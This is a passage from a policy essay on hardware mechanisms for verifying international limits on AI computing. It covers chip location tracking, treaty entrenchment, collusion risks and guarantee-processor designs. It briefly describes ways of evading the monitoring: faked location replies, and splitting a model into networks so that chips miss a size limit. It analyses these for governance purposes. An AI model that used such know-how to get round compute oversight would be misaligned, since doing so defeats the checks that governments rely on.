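CSET considers location checks useful for finding leads and making smuggling more expensive, but says they have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. The American push to track chips could therefore make officials overconfident even without a treaty, especially if they announce how many chips they track but say little about how easily a smuggler could fake a reply.

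Some imperfect systems are still worth using, since a 50 percent chance of detection may deter a minor breach. Their users should estimate the chance of detection honestly and keep other sources of information. Independent attackers should test the equipment regularly and publish the flaws they find once engineers have had time to fix them. But officials who have staked their careers on an agreement may still find reasons to dismiss bad results.

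### Locking in today's leaders

A freeze on chip stocks would preserve the American lead over China and the lead of both countries over everyone else. Their control of the rules could last even longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would make the United States and China the first members of an executive council and let them admit other states later. MIRI expects the coalition either to bring in other potential AI developers or to suppress their work enough that it poses no threat.

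They concede that the agreement would create some paths to authoritarian abuse, but think the present course creates more. They may be right, because the winner of an AI race could have far more power than a council member. But they also expect that the halt could last decades, and a country that accepted second-class status during an emergency might not accept it for that long.

Verification could entrench companies too. Verification is easier while a few firms dominate the chip supply, but Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology called that dominance a problem, "a massive concentration of power". Governments that relied on a handful of firms to track chips might resist new chipmakers. They could instead admit any manufacturer that meets a published standard, but each new factory would then need inspectors.

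### Pushing work out of sight

Controls can also drive buyers to chips they don't cover. China's security ministry warned about back doors and suggested that holders of key confidential posts use domestic chips. According to Geopolitechs, after the American memory maker Micron failed a Chinese security review in 2023, operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products, and other Chinese companies became wary too. By March 2026, a headline in Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) quoted an analyst who thought Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional".

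Nobody can say how much of that shift the tracking plans caused, because export bans and Chinese industrial policy also encouraged it. But when a buyer who distrusts Nvidia buys from Huawei instead, American tracking will never cover those chips. Tracking could therefore make a later agreement harder to verify unless Huawei's chips had comparable features.

Developers may also look for ways around a computing limit. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a mixture of experts, a model made of several networks that each handle some of the inputs. Chips running one network might not detect that the network is part of a larger system, so a developer could partly evade a limit on size. But Petrie and colleagues expect smaller networks to perform worse, and think modular systems might even be easier to understand and control.

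A limit on computing also encourages research into using less of it. Suppose better algorithms would normally cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and a strict limit attracts enough extra research to raise that to a factor of four. After two years, a run of 10^26 FLOP could match what used to take 1.6 × 10^27, instead of 9 × 10^26. MIRI's draft would restrict research that makes the agreement harder to verify. That might slow these gains, but inspectors would then have to interview scientists about their ideas, which is much more intrusive than metering a building.

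### Commitments that serve collusion or threats

Equipment that helps AI companies keep an agreement to slow down could also help them fix prices. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels have trouble detecting members who secretly cut prices. Suppose an AI company would gain $2 billion by secretly selling more computing than its cartel allows, but lose $3 billion if the others found out and retaliated. Under the compliance condition used for states, the company should comply if the chance of detection is above 40 percent. Shared logs that raised that chance from 20 to 60 percent would hold the cartel together.

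Companies could reduce the risk of collusion by sharing only safety claims and keeping prices, sales and spare capacity out of the logs. Competition authorities could monitor the arrangement. But delaying the release of a new model can protect both the public and the companies' profits, so the authorities would sometimes struggle to tell whether companies were being cautious or colluding.

States can use commitment devices to make threats. Suppose two states are dividing 100 units of permitted computing, and one irrevocably binds itself to reject any share below 60. The other may have to accept 40. If both bind themselves to demand 60, no deal is possible, although each might have accepted 50. A device that automatically sabotaged a rival's data centres would make a threat more credible, but a false alarm could start a conflict neither government wanted. These dangers follow from theory.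 An agreement could reduce them by allowing devices that restrain their owner but banning automatic retaliation.

### Safer designs and their price

Open designs let every party look for back doors, but the search needs funding, and Aarne and Petrie note that open-source security projects typically have limited resources. Publishing a design also doesn't guarantee that it is safe. They mention speculation that the NSA deliberately introduced subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They therefore want rival engineers to design the most sensitive parts together and justify each choice. Companies rushing to sell their next chip are unlikely to accept such a slow process.

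Rivals who can't cooperate that closely could each make a guarantee processor and install both beside every AI chip. The device would lock if the two disagreed. Other countries could trust it unless the rivals colluded. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the overhead from, say, 5 percent to 10 percent. If an AI chip cost $30,000, that would add $1,500 per chip, or $1.5 billion for a million chips. Breakdowns would also be more common. If each processor had a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, adding the second would lock almost 10,000 more of the million chips each year.

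Devices that verify only narrow claims expose fewer secrets and are harder to misuse. A device that can certify only that a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP can't reveal which politicians a chatbot's users support, but it also can't check limits on automated AI research, if those turn out to matter more. A programmable device could do both, but its owner would have to trust everyone who can change the program.

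Expiry dates would force governments to reconsider their powers only if the controls end unless renewed. But a state planning to break out of the agreement could then block renewal and wait. One compromise would be to let off-switches lapse on a fixed date but keep meters and logs running until the parties agree to remove them. Other states could then no longer stop a violator's chips, but they could still see what it was doing.
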